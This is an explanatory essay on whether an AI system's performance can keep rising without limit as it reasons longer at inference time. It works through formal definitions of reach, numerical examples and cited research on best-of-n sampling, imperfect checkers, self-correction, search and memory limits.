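# Reflection-based takeoff: can an AI system's performance keep rising without limit as it thinks longer?

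## How does improving with more time differ from improving without limit?

A reflection-based takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems reason for longer and build on their own earlier reasoning, not because anyone trains new models. The phrase is not an established term. Whether such a takeoff could happen depends on whether a system's performance can keep rising without limit as it reasons for longer. This is easy to confuse with the weaker property of improving with more time. Most current models do better with more time, but it does not follow that a model could solve any problem if it had enough.

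Training a language model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and the model works on tasks by producing tokens, pieces of text roughly the size of a short word. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points.

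*Thinking Machines* (2025) defines inference-time scaling in the usual way, as improving performance by using more computation without changing the model's parameters. A model can use the extra computation to extend one line of reasoning (serial thinking), produce many complete answers from which one is chosen (parallel thinking), or search through intermediate states, a division that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also uses. Reflection is mainly serial, since the system reviews what it has already done. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), for example, an agent attempts a task, writes a reflection on the attempt and tries again with that reflection in view, its weights unchanged. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 66.1% of the time with one attempt, 76.0% with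 two and 80.7% with three. On a question-answering test, the same model went from 34.8% to 37.1% to 41.3%. The gains shrank with each attempt on ALFWorld but grew on the question-answering test, and three attempts are too few to tell how either series would continue.

In most takeoff forecasts, capability rises because people or AI systems build better models. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His simulation gave a median of about three years, with progress driven by larger and more efficient training runs. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* instead emphasizes better software, "rather than more training or inference compute". In a reflection-based takeoff, the model stays the same but thinks for longer. The idea suggests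 speed because nobody has to wait for a training run, but the takeoff would continue only if further thinking kept improving performance.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes an in-between case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trained the network to predict what the search had found, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days it played far above any human and then stopped improving. The search, its form of thinking, supplied the training data, but the network's weights changed every round, so this is a takeoff by training.

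### Reach, and three properties it can have

Stating the difference precisely requires a measure of how hard a problem a system can solve. One such measure uses a supply of tasks graded by difficulty d, with no hardest task, and a fixed success rate, say 50%. The system gets a budget t for each task, in tokens, hours or money. Its reach, D(t), is the highest difficulty at which it still succeeds at that rate. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "reach" in nearly this sense, for the hardest tasks a model can solve as its budget grows. A common measure of difficulty is the time a skilled human takes.

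The budget is the most thinking the system may do, and it can do less. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that unusually long outputs from a model can be a sign that it is struggling. If the system may stop early, and knows when to, a larger budget cannot reduce what it can achieve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to training compute, since a developer can keep the earlier model if more training yields a worse one. The system should also know its budget in advance. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out that a worker who expects a week plans differently from one who expects a day, so the progress of a week-long run after one day is a poor guide to what a day-long run would achieve.

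*Improvement with time* means that D(t) rises over some range of budgets, a weak condition that many systems meet. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, one recent model with 2.5 million tokens per task could complete tasks that take humans about 40 minutes, at an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks that take humans about four hours. Whether a larger budget helps depends on the model and the field. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. In other work on cyber tasks, AISI noted that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because many models plateaued quickly.

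*Unbounded improvement* means that for every difficulty d, there is some finite budget t at which D(t) is at least d. A system can improve over a very wide range of budgets and still not meet this definition, if D(t) has a ceiling that appears only at budgets larger than anyone has tested.

*Unbounded improvement at comparable cost* adds a limit on the system's budget relative to a human community's. Let T(d) be the smallest budget with which the system reaches difficulty d, and H(d) the budget a human community would use to reach it. The condition requires a fixed number k such that T(d) is at most k times H(d) for every d. One has to state k beforehand and use the same k for every d, because the condition would add nothing if k could grow with d.

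The standard of comparison is a community because one person's progress clearly levels off. A commenter on *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* says that someone who can't solve a problem in 20 years of effort probably won't solve it in 40. If communities also have a ceiling, keeping pace with them would only get a system to that ceiling.

### Why the price has to be part of the definition

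A very simple program can improve without bound and still be useless. One such program searches for proofs in a formal language with 30 symbols. It generates every string of one symbol, then every string of two, then of three, and runs each through a proof checker, which tests mechanically whether a string is a valid proof of a given statement. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, so we grade only provable statements, using the length of their shortest proof as the measure of difficulty. Some finite budget is then enough for every level of difficulty, so the program fully meets the definition of unbounded improvement even though it understands no mathematics.

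A proof of 50 symbols takes up less than a line of print, but with an alphabet of 30 symbols there are 30^50 strings of that length, or about 7 x 10^73. If a theorem's shortest proof were that long, a machine checking a billion billion strings every second would need about 7 x 10^55 seconds to check them all. The universe is roughly 4 x 10^17 seconds old.

Each extra symbol in a proof multiplies the work by 30, so a thousand times more compute reaches proofs only about two symbols longer. A footnote in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that real systems may keep improving with more compute at proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, but possibly at an exponential disadvantage relative to humans. The writer Gwern, commenting under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, argues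 that search at inference time "asymptotes hard" and that using a smarter model soon helps more than searching further. He adds that chess would have been solved in the 1960s if searching more positions were enough.

The system may cost k times as much as people, rather than having to be cheaper, because falling prices can remove a constant cost disadvantage. The post that Gwern was commenting on put the decline in inference costs at about tenfold a year in early 2025. At that rate, a system that costs a thousand times as much as a human community at every difficulty would cost the same in three years. The proof-lister's disadvantage grows exponentially with difficulty, so the same decline would let it reach proofs only about two thirds of a symbol longer each year for the same money.

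### Three curves that start out alike

Suppose a model costs $1 to do a task that takes a person one hour, and $8 to do a two-hour task. Measure its reach in hours of human work and its budget t in dollars. At least three simple curves pass through both points:

- levelling off: D(t) = 7t / (3t + 4)
- logarithmic: D(t) = 1 + log₈ t
- power law: D(t) = t^(1/3)

Under the power law, multiplying the budget by eight doubles the reach. Redwood Research guesses that this rate applies in fields where answers are easy to check.

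| Budget per task | Levelling off | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.00 h | 1.00 h | 1.00 h |
| $2 | 1.40 h | 1.33 h | 1.26 h |
| $4 | 1.75 h | 1.67 h | 1.59 h |
| $8 | 2.00 h | 2.00 h | 2.00 h |
| $64 | 2.29 h | 3.00 h | 4.00 h |
| $512 | 2.33 h | 4.00 h | 8.00 h |
| $32,768 | 2.33 h | 6.00 h | 32.00 h |
| $2,097,152 | 2.33 h | 8.00 h | 128.00 h |

Between $1 and $8, the curves are never more than about ten minutes apart, a gap that the noise in an ordinary benchmark would hide. The curve that is steepest at the start never passes two hours and twenty minutes, whatever the budget, while the other two rise without limit. AISI's cyber result also fits all three kinds of curve. With twenty times the tokens, that model went from 40 minutes to four hours. Another twentyfold increase would bring it to 24 hours on a power law or seven hours and twenty minutes on a logarithmic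 curve, and might add almost nothing if the model is close to a ceiling.

Suppose human work costs $100 an hour. The model is far cheaper on small tasks on all three curves, but people become the better value once the budget passes about $230 on the curve that levels off, about $390 on the logarithmic curve and $1,000 on the power law. METR calls this crossing point the expenditure horizon. A ten-hour task costs $1,000 when a person does it. The model's cost for that task is also $1,000 on the power law but $134 million on the logarithmic curve, and on the curve that levels off the model can't do the task at all.

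The power law fails the test of comparable cost because its cost relative to a human's grows with the square of the task's length. It matches human cost at ten hours, costs a hundred times as much at a hundred hours, and eventually exceeds any multiple k. When difficulty is measured in human hours, human cost is proportional to difficulty by definition, so a system stays within a fixed multiple of human cost only if the length of task it can complete grows at least in proportion to its budget. The power law is still much less hopeless than the proof-lister. If prices fell tenfold a year, the length of task at which it matched human cost would roughly triple every year.

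Redwood Research expects that real models at first follow the human line, completing a task twice as long when given twice the budget, and later bend away from it. Its charts illustrate this with invented data. AISI's measurements give some support for the first part. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve each one, and this number grew roughly in proportion to human time. But the sample leaves out every task that no agent solved, and it mixes many models, each of which may bend away from the line at a different point. AISI's own round figures also show tokens growing faster than human time, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. Each step multiplies tokens by about a thousand but human time by only forty to sixty.

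The downward bend calls for similar caution. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots many models' benchmark scores against the tokens they used and concludes that performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. But the trend line averages the ten best-scoring models at each level of token use, so it does not trace one system's D(t), and the benchmark scores have a maximum.

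The shape of a performance curve depends on how the tasks are graded. Grading the same tasks by the logarithm of human hours, rather than by the hours themselves, turns a power law into a logarithmic curve without any change in the model. Improvement that is unbounded on one scale is also unbounded on any other scale that keeps the tasks in the same order and has no upper limit. Comparable cost doesn't depend on the scale either, because it compares two budgets for the same task.

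### Scores with a top and scores without one

A benchmark score cannot pass 100%. Once a model answers every question correctly, further gains in ability cannot raise its score, so the benchmark cannot show unbounded improvement even in a system that has it. Fogelson and colleagues apply this to a comparison between two developers' models. A score that never falls as compute grows, and that has an upper bound, must converge. If the two developers' compute grows at different exponential rates, the gap between their scores will therefore shrink to zero in the long run, however large the gap in compute becomes. This follows from the scale alone, so it holds for any model.

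The same improvement can seem to level off or keep growing, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a single error ruins the task. With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% and then to 0.01% raises that figure to about 99% and 99.9%, so performance seems to be approaching a ceiling. But the number of steps the model can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from about 69 to 693 and then 6,931. Each tenfold cut in errors multiplies this length by about ten, with no sign of levelling off.

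An open-ended scale makes it possible to observe unbounded improvement, but doesn't guarantee that any exists. Fogelson and colleagues cite work on board games in which players' Elo ratings, which have no maximum, still flattened out as inference compute grew. The scale also has to be open-ended in task difficulty. One popular alternative to a success rate p is the number of "nines of reliability", −log₁₀(1 − p), so that 99% scores two and 99.9% scores three. This score can rise without limit, but a system could keep raising it on long division without ever proving a theorem.

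The phrase "no limit" often refers to the amount of compute used. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues (2025) on AlphaCode, a program that writes code. Its accuracy rose from near zero on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. They conclude that there is "seemingly no limit to the amount of inference compute that can increase accuracy". That may be true, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the second fifteen points took about a thousand times as many retries as the first.

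No physical system can literally improve without limit, because computation takes time and energy, and any machine or civilisation has a finite supply of both. Unbounded improvement is an idealisation, like the machines with endless memory that computer scientists reason about, but it helps identify why a system fails. A system that levels off at two hours and twenty minutes fails at a three-hour task because of how it works, and more computation will not help. The proof-lister fails at 50 symbols only because the search needs more computation than anyone can supply. Neither system produces the answer in practice, so a takeoff by thinking would need reach that keeps rising with an amount of computation that someone can supply.

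## What makes extra thinking stop paying off or keep paying off?

Seven mechanisms can limit what a system can achieve by thinking longer, or make each further gain take more thinking than the last. Most real systems face several of them at once.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to make k separate attempts and keep the best. If the quality of attempts varies at random and someone can always tell which one is best, the gain depends on the tail of the quality distribution, which is how often exceptionally good attempts turn up. The table gives the expected quality of the best attempt for three kinds of tail.

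| Attempts | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Power law (multiples of the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

With exponential tails, the expected maximum grows logarithmically, adding about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in attempts. Normal tails are thinner, so the maximum grows more slowly. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.61. When the number of attempts, k, is large, the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln k), a standard result that *First Finish Search* (2025) applies to the lengths of models' reasoning. In the power-law column, the chance that an attempt exceeds x is 1/x², and a hundred times more attempts make the best one about ten times better.

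A short proof covers all thin-tailed distributions. Let X be the quality of one attempt, M the best of k, and t any positive number. The exponential function is convex, so e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)]. The largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, so E[e^(tM)] is at most k·E[e^(tX)]. Taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln k + ln E[e^(tX)]) / t.

If X is the score of one attempt and E[e^(tX)] is finite for some positive t, the expected best score among k attempts grows no faster than ln k. With a power-law tail, E[e^(tX)] is infinite for every positive t, so this bound doesn't apply. For a family of tails between these cases, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives growth of (ln k)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. At θ = 1/2, the expected best score grows as (ln k)².

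The quality of language models' responses seems to have a thin upper tail, at least by one measure. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that when a reward model, which is trained to grade answers, scored many responses, the upper tail of the scores closely followed a normal curve. But a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so an answer that scores one point higher might be ten times as useful.

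Reach, the length of task a model can solve half the time, takes a different calculation because each attempt either succeeds or fails. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker recognises success, k independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take a model with a reach of one hour on a single attempt. If p halves with every additional hour, ten attempts extend its reach to 3.9 hours, a hundred to 7.2 and a thousand to 10.5, so reach grows logarithmically with the number of attempts. If instead the odds of success are inversely proportional to the task's length (1 to 1 at one hour, 1 to 9 at nine hours), ten attempts extend its reach to about 14 hours, a hundred to 144 and a thousand to 1,440, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. How much retrying extends reach therefore depends on how quickly p falls as tasks get harder.

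### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose that 1% of attempts are right, and that the checker passes every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones pass as well. About half of what passes is wrong, and this is still true after a million attempts. If f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, the share of passing attempts that are right is

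p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts can't improve the ratio. When p halves every hour, this checker caps the model's reach at 6.7 hours, the length at which p has fallen to about 1%. With a perfect checker, a thousand attempts would reach 10.5 hours. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise the cap by 3.3 hours.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested how much repeated attempts help on programming problems when the tests used to select programs can pass wrong ones. The researchers generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model, kept those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by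 GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with infinitely many tries. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was treated as free. This is because the problems that take many attempts are hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts could be zero.

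The models in that study are old, but the formula holds for any model. The same problem occurs in mathematics with informal solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking gave higher scores than marking by hand, that the gap persisted as the number of samples grew, and that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

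Many systems have no pass mark and simply pick the attempt with the highest score. This can be worse than a ceiling. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. A few attempts help, because the averages dominate. With very many attempts the extremes dominate, the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. The turning point comes at roughly

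n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong. If right answers average one point more, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it is 7. Even when the contest goes the right way, the error rate falls only as a power of the number of attempts, where a perfect checker would make it fall exponentially.

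Checking an answer twice helps if the two checks fail independently. Two such checks that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass 0.01%. Rerunning a software test suite doesn't provide an independent check, because a suite that omits a case will omit it every time.

### Revising an answer

A system can also revise each answer repeatedly. Suppose that in each round it corrects a wrong answer with probability a = 0.2 and makes a right answer wrong with probability b = 0.05. If x is the share of right answers before a round, the share afterwards is x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a. Starting from 0.40, accuracy rises to 0.50, 0.575, 0.631 and 0.673. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 0.80, where the system makes as many right answers wrong as it corrects. Accuracy approaches a/(a + b) wherever it starts, so a system that begins at 0.90 will get worse by revising.

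Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two probabilities from one round of revision, then predicted accuracy over five rounds, and their predictions closely matched the results. When they added a perfect checker, so that no right answer ever changed, b became zero and accuracy climbed to 100%.

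The test differs from what people usually mean by reflection, because in each round the model saw only its latest answer and the prompt simply asked the question again. A system that keeps a record of why earlier answers failed might become more likely to fix a wrong answer with each round, in which case an equation with constant a and b would not describe it. Five rounds are also too few to establish where accuracy ends up.

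Harder tasks lower the ceiling. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides a repair into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. If a system succeeds at these steps 80%, 50% and 50% of the time, a is the product, 0.2. On a task where each rate is half as high, a drops to 0.025 and, with b unchanged, the ceiling falls from 80% to 33%. If a system has to be right half the time, the hardest tasks it can handle are those where a equals b. Handling harder ones requires a higher a or a lower b.

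### Searching a tree of possibilities

Planning several moves ahead, or trying out steps of a proof, produces a branching tree. The proof-lister has 30 options at each step, so ten times the compute takes it only about two thirds of a step further. If good judgement narrows the options to two, the same increase takes it 3.3 steps further. Either way, equal gains in depth require exponentially more compute. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) contrast two game programs. IBM's Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions a second. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, examined far fewer positions but played a more complex game at a superhuman level. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. This knowledge reduced the compute needed for each level of search, though the compute still multiplied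 from level to level.

The same paper models reasoning as a random walk over a graph of skills and derives that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI reported for o1. This shows that a search-like process could produce such curves, but it is weak evidence that search does produce them, since many other mechanisms would give the same shape.

Feedback on partial solutions can keep the work of a search from growing exponentially with depth. A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, and someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a hundred tries are enough. Adding an eleventh dial multiplies the work by ten without the clicks, but adds only ten tries with them. Similarly, searching a tree of possible solutions takes a lot of computation when nothing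 distinguishes a good partial solution from a bad one. With reliable feedback at every level, the search can discard all but a few branches and go deeper with roughly the same amount of computation per step.

### Errors that build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) explains that when a single error ruins a task, a system can complete ln s / ln p steps at success rate s, where p is its chance of getting each step right. Real models can complete fewer or more steps than this formula predicts, because the paper found that their accuracy per step varies over long runs and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

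In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared an agent's success rate to radioactive decay. On this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. This is the discouraging case from earlier, where p halves with every additional hour and retries bring logarithmic returns.

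METR's figures don't quite fit Ord's model, which predicts that 80% lengths should be about three times shorter than 50% lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were four to six times shorter. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis and now thinks that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. If the odds of success were inversely proportional to task length, the ratio would be exactly four, and a thousand retries would multiply the 50% length by 1,440, rather than by 10.5 as in Ord's model.

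But METR's curve compares different tasks, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains from retrying the same task. Suppose an agent can always do half of all ten-hour tasks and can never do the other half. Its success rate is 50%, but retries add nothing. Whenever tasks of equal length differ in how hard they are for an agent, retries help less than the average success rate suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes the related point that a curve of success against length cannot distinguish a failure rate that falls as a task goes on from differences between tasks. Telling them apart requires running the agent repeatedly on the same tasks.

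Extra thinking helps much more when a system uses it to check each step than to retry the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead. Suppose each vote is right with probability 0.9, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The system then accepts the wrong answer at a given step with a probability of about 1 in 9^k. Over a million steps, a lead of eight keeps the chance of any error at around 2%, with an average of ten votes per step. A trillion steps need a lead of 14 and about 17.5 votes per step. A task a million times longer therefore needs less than twice as many votes per step, so the length of task the system can complete grows almost in proportion to the total number of votes.

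The method works only if someone knows how to split the task, the right answer is the most common one at every step, and errors are independent from one vote to the next. If the model usually gets a step wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) takes a different route to a similar principle, that splitting and cross-checking drive errors close to zero. Its theory leaves out debate between agents, because a debating agent can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

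### Running out of memory

A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop, so fixed memory puts a ceiling on what longer thinking can achieve. In practice, memory becomes a limit long before the machine loops, when a task involves more intermediate results than the system can keep.

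A language model's working memory is mostly its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. Writing out steps gives it a place to store results, and also lets it do more computation in sequence. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so a transformer that answers immediately can do only a fixed depth of sequential work, however long the problem is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate steps add for an input of length n:

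- With about log n steps, a transformer gains very little. They could not identify a single reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. Without intermediate steps it cannot do this, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.
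- With a number of steps that is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine and so carry out any computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys several proofs of this, including a recent one for the kind of attention that real models use. This does not mean that longer thinking will improve performance with a practical amount of compute, because the theorem shows only that for any given program, including the proof-lister, some setting of the weights could run it.

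Whether training would find such weights is a separate question. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that an idealised learning procedure can acquire these abilities from short examples and apply them to longer inputs. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use assumptions closer to real models, including coarsely rounded numbers, but still warn that a transformer may be able to express a procedure it cannot easily learn.

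Theory also gives a reason to prefer one long chain of thought to many short ones for some problems. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that, on certain graphs, it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long chain at determining whether points are connected. But a trained model may not use the extra length well. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that pushing small reasoning models to keep thinking could lower their accuracy, while using the same number of tokens for parallel attempts held it steady or raised it.

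A long chain of thought also fills the context window unless the model can delete its intermediate steps. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to do this once it had a partial result. A computation that takes T steps and needs S cells of memory then generates a number of tokens proportional to T, but the context only has to hold a number proportional to S at any one time. On logic puzzles with ten variables, this cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649, and accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. Brösamle and Eckstein got a similar result on Sudoku by having a model write a summary and continue from that alone. In both experiments, the model had learned from worked traces of a known algorithm, so it was carrying out a method that people had supplied.

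Summaries save memory only when the task doesn't need all the detail. When a task needs the full detail, the system has to write it somewhere else, such as in files it can search and reread. External notes remove the memory limit as long as the system can find the right note when it needs it.

### Missing observations

No amount of thinking can supply a fact that the available evidence leaves open. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of eight parts, and the evidence fits all eight equally well. The best possible guess is right one time in eight, however long anyone thinks about it. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about an unknown quantity. For example, a hundred tosses of a roughly fair coin give its bias with a standard error of five percentage points, and halving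 that error takes three hundred more tosses.

Thinking can still reduce the number of observations needed. Twenty yes-or-no tests can single out one possibility among a million if each test splits the remaining possibilities in half. Someone who checked the possibilities one by one would need about half a million tests on average. Better experimental design can eliminate nearly all of those tests, but it can't reduce the number below twenty.

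Chaotic systems are even harder to forecast. If small errors in a weather measurement double every two days, forecasting eight days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements sixteen times as precise. The need for measurements hardly limits pure mathematics, where the definitions already fix the answer, but it greatly limits biology and engineering. A system might therefore keep improving at proofs for a very long time by thinking longer, but need laboratory results to improve at almost everything else.

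### Are returns at best logarithmic?

People discussing AI on forums have combined several of these mechanisms into an argument that thinking harder has logarithmic returns at best, so each further gain requires doubling the effort. If the quality of parallel attempts has a thin-tailed distribution, the best attempt improves at most logarithmically with the number of attempts. Each extra level of a search tree multiplies the work by a fixed factor, as does each extra ingredient in a search through combinations of ideas, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. Lines of inquiry also differ enormously in promise, and if each is half as promising as the one before, their total yield never reaches twice that of the first, however many are pursued. And if the nth revision of a plan improves it by 1/n, ten revisions improve it by a total of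 2.93 and ten thousand by only 9.79.

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar case for whole fields of research, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose that a field has ten problems that each take one unit of work, ten that take ten units, ten that take a hundred and so on, and that a problem's benefit is unrelated to the work it takes. If researchers start with the easiest, every tenfold increase in total effort solves about ten more problems. He found roughly the same pattern when researchers choose problems knowing exactly how much work each takes and how much benefit it brings, and when they work on everything at once. In a companion essay, he points out that approvals of new drugs in the United States rose at a steady rate while spending grew exponentially, as the rule predicts. He also cites work finding that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm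 of total contributors in mature fields but with the square root in young ones. Square-root returns are much better, since a hundredfold increase in effort brings ten times the output.

The argument is proven for parallel attempts with thin tails, but its other parts rest on assumptions that a reasoner may be able to escape. Searching through trees or combinations takes exponential time only when the search gets no useful feedback until the end, as with the silent lock. If the nth revision improves a plan by 1/n, total improvement grows logarithmically, but the argument gives no reason why improvements should shrink at that rate. Cotton-Barratt restricts his rule to separate problems that are different enough that solving one does little to make the next easier, so it doesn't cover a mathematician who uses earlier theorems to prove new ones.

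Whether returns look logarithmic also depends on the units used to measure results. If each standard deviation of quality makes an answer ten times as valuable, answers at the four heights in the normal column of the first table are worth about 35, 320, 1,700 and 7,100 times as much as an average answer, which is far from logarithmic growth. Measuring reach in hours of human work removes the freedom to choose a scale, but the result then depends on how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, which METR's curves don't settle.

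So logarithmic returns are a reasonable default for a system that searches without learning as it goes. This describes plain resampling and probably much of what current models do with longer thinking budgets. Logarithmic returns haven't been proven for reasoning in general, but someone who expects better returns should be able to name the mechanism that produces them.

### What could keep returns coming

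The most general factor is how reliably answers can be checked. As tasks get harder, the checker's false-positive rate has to fall at least as fast as the chance of a right answer. Otherwise, wrong answers that pass the check will far outnumber right ones. A program that checks formal proofs meets this condition at every level of difficulty. Ordinary software tests and model judges don't, and it is unclear what would in areas such as strategy or philosophy. Checks on partial results are more useful than checks on finished ones because they let the system find a solution one step at a time instead of having to get the whole thing right at once.

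Storing results can greatly reduce the amount of searching a system has to do. Suppose that the 50-symbol proof that was too long for the proof-lister to find breaks into five lemmas with proofs of ten symbols each. Searching for the five proofs separately means checking at most about 3 × 10^15 strings, which would take the machine that checks a billion billion strings a second about three thousandths of a second. The hard part is then knowing which lemmas to try. Each stored result also adds an option at every step, so a system with a large library has to be good at recalling the relevant ones.

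New methods are the most powerful of the three, because a method can speed up the search for the next one. Suppose the first method takes a day to find and every method doubles the speed of all later work. If each method takes twice as much work to find as the one before, the system still finds one every day, and its speed doubles daily. If each takes four times as much work, the wait doubles each time, to two days and then four, and speed grows in proportion to time. With the same fourfold increase, speed at other tasks would still grow as the square root of time even if the methods didn't speed up the search for new ones. So returns don't have to become logarithmic when ideas get exponentially harder to find, as long as each new idea multiplies what the system can do. A model with fixed weights could get this effect only from methods that it writes down, finds again and applies correctly,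 and it would need an endless supply of them.

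## How can one test which kind of system one has?

One can't tell from a rising curve whether a system will keep improving or level off. Suppose a system takes a test with no maximum score five times, with its budget x doubling from 1 to 16, and scores about 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points. The line 20 + 10 log₂ x fits these scores, but so does the S-shaped curve 80 / (1 + e^(−0.5(log₂ x − 2))), which levels off at 80.

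| Budget | Line | S-curve with a ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 50 | 49.8 |
| 16 | 60 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 80 | 70.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 78.6 |

If each score has a standard error of two points, the first five budgets are not enough to tell the curves apart. Testing budgets up to 64 would separate them, but S-curves with higher ceilings would remain possible. One with a ceiling of 120 stays within two points of the line at each of the first five budgets. Any curve that fits the data can be redrawn to go flat just past the largest budget tested and still fit equally well.

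*EdgeBench* (2026) fitted an S-curve of this kind to agents' average progress over time on 134 tasks, and used the early part of runs to forecast the rest. Such forecasts may be accurate if they don't extend far beyond the data. But every S-curve has a ceiling, so a good fit is weak evidence that a ceiling exists unless curves without one fit worse.

### The slope at the largest budget

A simple check is how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

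g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, gives the gain in points per tenfold increase. Growth is called weak when g is below 1.

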